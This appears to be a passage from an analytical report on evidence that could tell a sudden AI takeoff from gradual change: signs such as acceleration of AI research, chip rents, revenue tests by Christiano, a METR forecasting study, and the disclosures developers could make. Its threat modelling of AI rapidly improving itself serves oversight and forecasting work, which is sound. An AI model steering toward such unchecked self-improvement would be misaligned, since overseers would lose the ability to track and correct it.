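The table lists eight signs that could distinguish the two views, with the most recent reading for each.

| Sign | If a sudden takeoff is coming | If change will be gradual | Latest reading | When it could settle something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software progress with research chips held fixed | continues or speeds up | slows as experiments run short | no direct public measurement | about a year after a developer starts measuring |
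| Acceleration that itself keeps rising | pace goes from 2 times the old rate to 4 times and beyond | pace levels off | about 1.9 times at Anthropic, range 1.5 to 2.8 | late 2027 |
| Success on ill-specified research | AI matches good human papers | AI keeps failing while benchmark scores rise | two papers, both rejected (August 2026) | end of 2027 |
| Research with no human in the loop | people drop out and progress doesn't slow | people keep finding work that AI can't do | not yet, even at Anthropic | 2027 to 2028 |
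| Gap between internal and public models | widens to a year's progress or more | stays at a few months | exists, size undisclosed | within months, if developers disclosed it |
| Rent for AI chips | climbs towards the value of skilled work | falls in most years as chips improve | up 30% in four months (spring 2026) | 2027 |
| Robot production | multiplies every year after superintelligence | grows like other new industries | almost no humanoid robots yet | 2029 or later |
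| Employment in exposed jobs | falls abruptly, even for experienced staff | hiring slows over many years | young workers 19% behind, experienced workers not (June 2026) | 2028 or later |

The most direct evidence about a software intelligence explosion would be how quickly AI improves with fixed computing power, but no leading company is likely to stop buying chips just to test this. A developer could instead give one research team a fixed number of chips for a year and track how quickly its algorithms improved. A fall in investment would also provide a test, but the results would be harder to interpret because companies would cut staff at the same time.

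The next few estimates of the pace of AI progress matter more than the current one for judging whether progress is still accelerating. METR's estimate for Anthropic shows that progress has sped up, but a single increase followed by a steady pace is compatible with gradual change. A further rise from two to four times the old pace would be distinguishable from measurement error, while a rise from two to 2.5 times would not.

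Todd's analysis of Anthropic's Mythos model shows why one reading isn't enough. On Anthropic's own index, Mythos made about six months of progress in two. Todd listed four possible explanations:

- it was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up;
- Anthropic had used an unusually large training run, which it couldn't keep repeating;
- the model had learned general skills that would make its scores on long tasks rise ever faster;
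- AI had made Anthropic's researchers about three times as fast.

Only the last explanation would mean that AI was already rapidly improving itself. Todd found the first two most plausible. If either were right, later models should fall back towards the old trend. Anthropic's later models have kept up the faster pace, which counts against both but doesn't show which of the other explanations is right.

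The gap between internal and public models is also ambiguous. A company might withhold its best model because the model is speeding up its research, because it lacks the chips to serve customers, or because safety checks are taking longer. A widening gap would be stronger evidence of a sudden takeoff if the company also said that the model was doing most of its research.

Chip rents are useful evidence because outsiders can see them. In the spring, an Nvidia H100 chip cost about $2 an hour to rent and, by Todd's estimate, could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If AI became as good as a typical American office worker while chips stayed scarce, Todd thinks the rent could rise towards that worker's wage of about $50 an hour. A 30% rise is far smaller than that, and the popularity of AI coding tools would be enough to explain it.

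Evidence from robots and jobs comes last because it depends on changes outside the laboratory. It would show whether superintelligence was transforming the economy, but too late to help anyone prepare for superintelligence itself.

AI that automates AI research might also be good at little else. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how much data a model needs to learn an unfamiliar job. If that amount falls quickly as research becomes more automated, AI could spread to other fields soon afterwards. If each field needs its own large collection of examples and slow trial and error, governments would have some time to respond.

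### Christiano's tests of output and revenue

Christiano's original test for a slow takeoff was whether world output doubled over four years before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years takes average growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now.

This test gives almost no warning, because nobody can confirm a slow takeoff until four years of extraordinary growth are over, or a fast one until output has doubled in a single year. Growth was ordinary for the first half of the four years from December 2024 to December 2028, so output would have to grow by nearly 40% in each of the remaining two years to double over that period. A one-year doubling by the end of 2028 would therefore almost certainly count as a fast takeoff.

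The test could also give a misleading answer about AI. Suppose AI went from human ability to superintelligence within a few months in 2027, and factories and power stations then grew only as fast as Binder calculates. World output might well double over four years before it first doubled within one year. The takeoff would then count as slow, despite the rapid change in AI's abilities.

In a later online discussion, Christiano suggested a test that doesn't require waiting for GDP data. He asked how much general AI systems would earn before growth became explosive, meaning AI could double world output in a year. He expected tens of trillions of dollars a year on the slow view. For the fast view, he predicted less, assigning equal probability to each of the six tenfold ranges between $10 million and $10 trillion.

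Each step that revenue climbs without explosive growth then eliminates a sixth of the fast view's initial probability. When revenue reached $1 billion, which Christiano expected in 2023, it had climbed two steps. The chance of getting that far without explosive growth was two-thirds under the fast view and 100% under the slow view, so the odds should shift by a factor of 1.5 towards slow. At $100 billion, revenue has climbed four steps and the factor is 3. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that level by July 2026. On this reasoning, someone who began with a 20% chance of a fast takeoff should now be at about 8%.

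A critic in the same discussion replied that the fast view doesn't predict how much software short of AGI will earn, just as you can't calculate how quickly tritium decays from the conservation of energy. The critic added that translation alone was a $60 billion industry, and that AI had obviously been able to do some of that work for decades. In the critic's view, sensible people had therefore never expected AI revenue to stop below $1 billion, so they learned nothing when it passed that mark. Christiano answered that anyone who expects ordinary AI's earnings to level off should say where. He saw no principle that would allow $1 trillion a year but rule out $10 trillion.

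Christiano is right that the fast view has to rule something out, but the size of the update depends on the range he chose. If the range ran from $10 billion to $100 trillion instead, revenue would have climbed only one of four tenfold steps by now, and the 20% would fall to 16% instead of 8%. High revenue also counts against only one kind of sudden takeoff, Yudkowsky's picture of a small project that overtakes an unchanged world. It doesn't count against *AI 2027*, which predicted that revenue would soar first and slightly underestimated OpenAI's.

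Revenue gives earlier evidence than output because people can see each step as it happens. Revenue of $100 billion in July 2026 would grow to $10 trillion by mid-2030 at the 2024 growth rate, by mid-2029 at the 2025 rate, or by autumn 2028 at the early 2026 rate. But until a takeoff happens, this evidence can only count against a fast one. Christiano accepts that as unavoidable. If one person expects the world to end on a certain day and another thinks it could end at any time before then, each uneventful day makes the second person less likely to be right.

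### What forecasters said would move them

In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how particular results would change their predictions. METR reports the answers of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters.

The main question was how likely it was that "effective compute", which combines chips and algorithms, would grow by at least the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. That would be a threefold acceleration. If effective compute had grown tenfold in each of the six years, for example, it would have to grow a thousandfold in each of the two.

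| Question | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Extreme social events (each of four) | over 18% | under 0.5% |

If AI succeeded at month-long projects, the gap between the two groups' forecasts would shrink from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters would raise their probability of an acceleration from 8% to 18%. That increase implies that they consider such success about two and a half times as likely if an acceleration is coming as if it isn't. The experts treated it as hardly more likely, perhaps because many of them expected AI to succeed anyway. Both groups said they would learn little from AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research engineering tasks, since many participants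 already expected that by 2027.

The experts in the study thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

The widest disagreement was about what would happen outside the laboratories. The extreme events included world energy use doubling or halving within a year, and disasters on the scale of Covid. The experts and superforecasters would still have disagreed about these even if AI progress had accelerated tenfold. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean AGI, and expected AGI to change energy use greatly. The superforecasters cited technical and physical barriers, and expected people to intervene. A good test of AI's research ability might therefore settle much of the argument about self-improvement but little of the one about the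 economy.

METR calls the results only suggestive, because the sample was small and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The question is also close to being settled. The last two-year period that fits is 2027 through 2028, so progress in those years would have to average three times its 2018–2024 pace. METR recently estimated a factor of about two at Anthropic, but that estimate uses a different measure and a later, faster period for comparison, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.

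### What only the developers can measure

Half of the signs in the table depend on information that only AI companies have. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, list 14 measurements that companies could make. To test for a sudden takeoff, a developer would need to publish at least these:

- how much less computing power it needs each year to reach a fixed level of ability, both to train a model and to run it;
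- how it divides its chips between experiments, large training runs, customers and AI systems that do research;
- how many researchers it employs and what they spend their time on;
- which actions its AI systems may take without a person's approval;
- when its staff began to use each model, and when customers could.

The first three would let outsiders estimate r, the returns to research, for a single company. Outsiders would no longer have to guess the number of chips and staff, though they would still struggle to determine how much research effort the AI systems themselves supplied. The list of permissions would show whether people were giving up decisions to the AI systems or only doing less of the hands-on work.

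Staff surveys can't replace these figures. In reporting its survey of AI users, METR (2026) warned that people in its early-2025 experiment had overestimated the time AI saved them by an average of 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. Anthropic's February risk report also relied on internal tests and monitoring that the public couldn't see, and METR did not find the report's case adequately supported.

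Companies now release such information mostly when they choose to. Toner and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice and California's law on frontier AI require some openness but reveal little about how far companies have automated their research. Strict rules could backfire, because companies that now talk informally to officials might let their lawyers decide what to share. A fixed list of measurements could also go out of date. One option is for companies to give governments the details in private and publish a summary.

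Companies have a good reason for secrecy too, since describing a better training method would help rivals go faster. A company could avoid most of that risk by publishing how fast its efficiency was improving but not the methods it used. Chan, Padarath and colleagues also suggest combining figures from the whole industry, but an average could hide one company pulling ahead. METR's estimate for all developers together, for example, was well below its estimate for Anthropic.

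The figures would also have to be published often. If the pace of progress doubled every six months, a company could be progressing four times as fast within a year of the period its annual report described. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, which is quick for an audit but would be about a fifth of a one-year takeoff.
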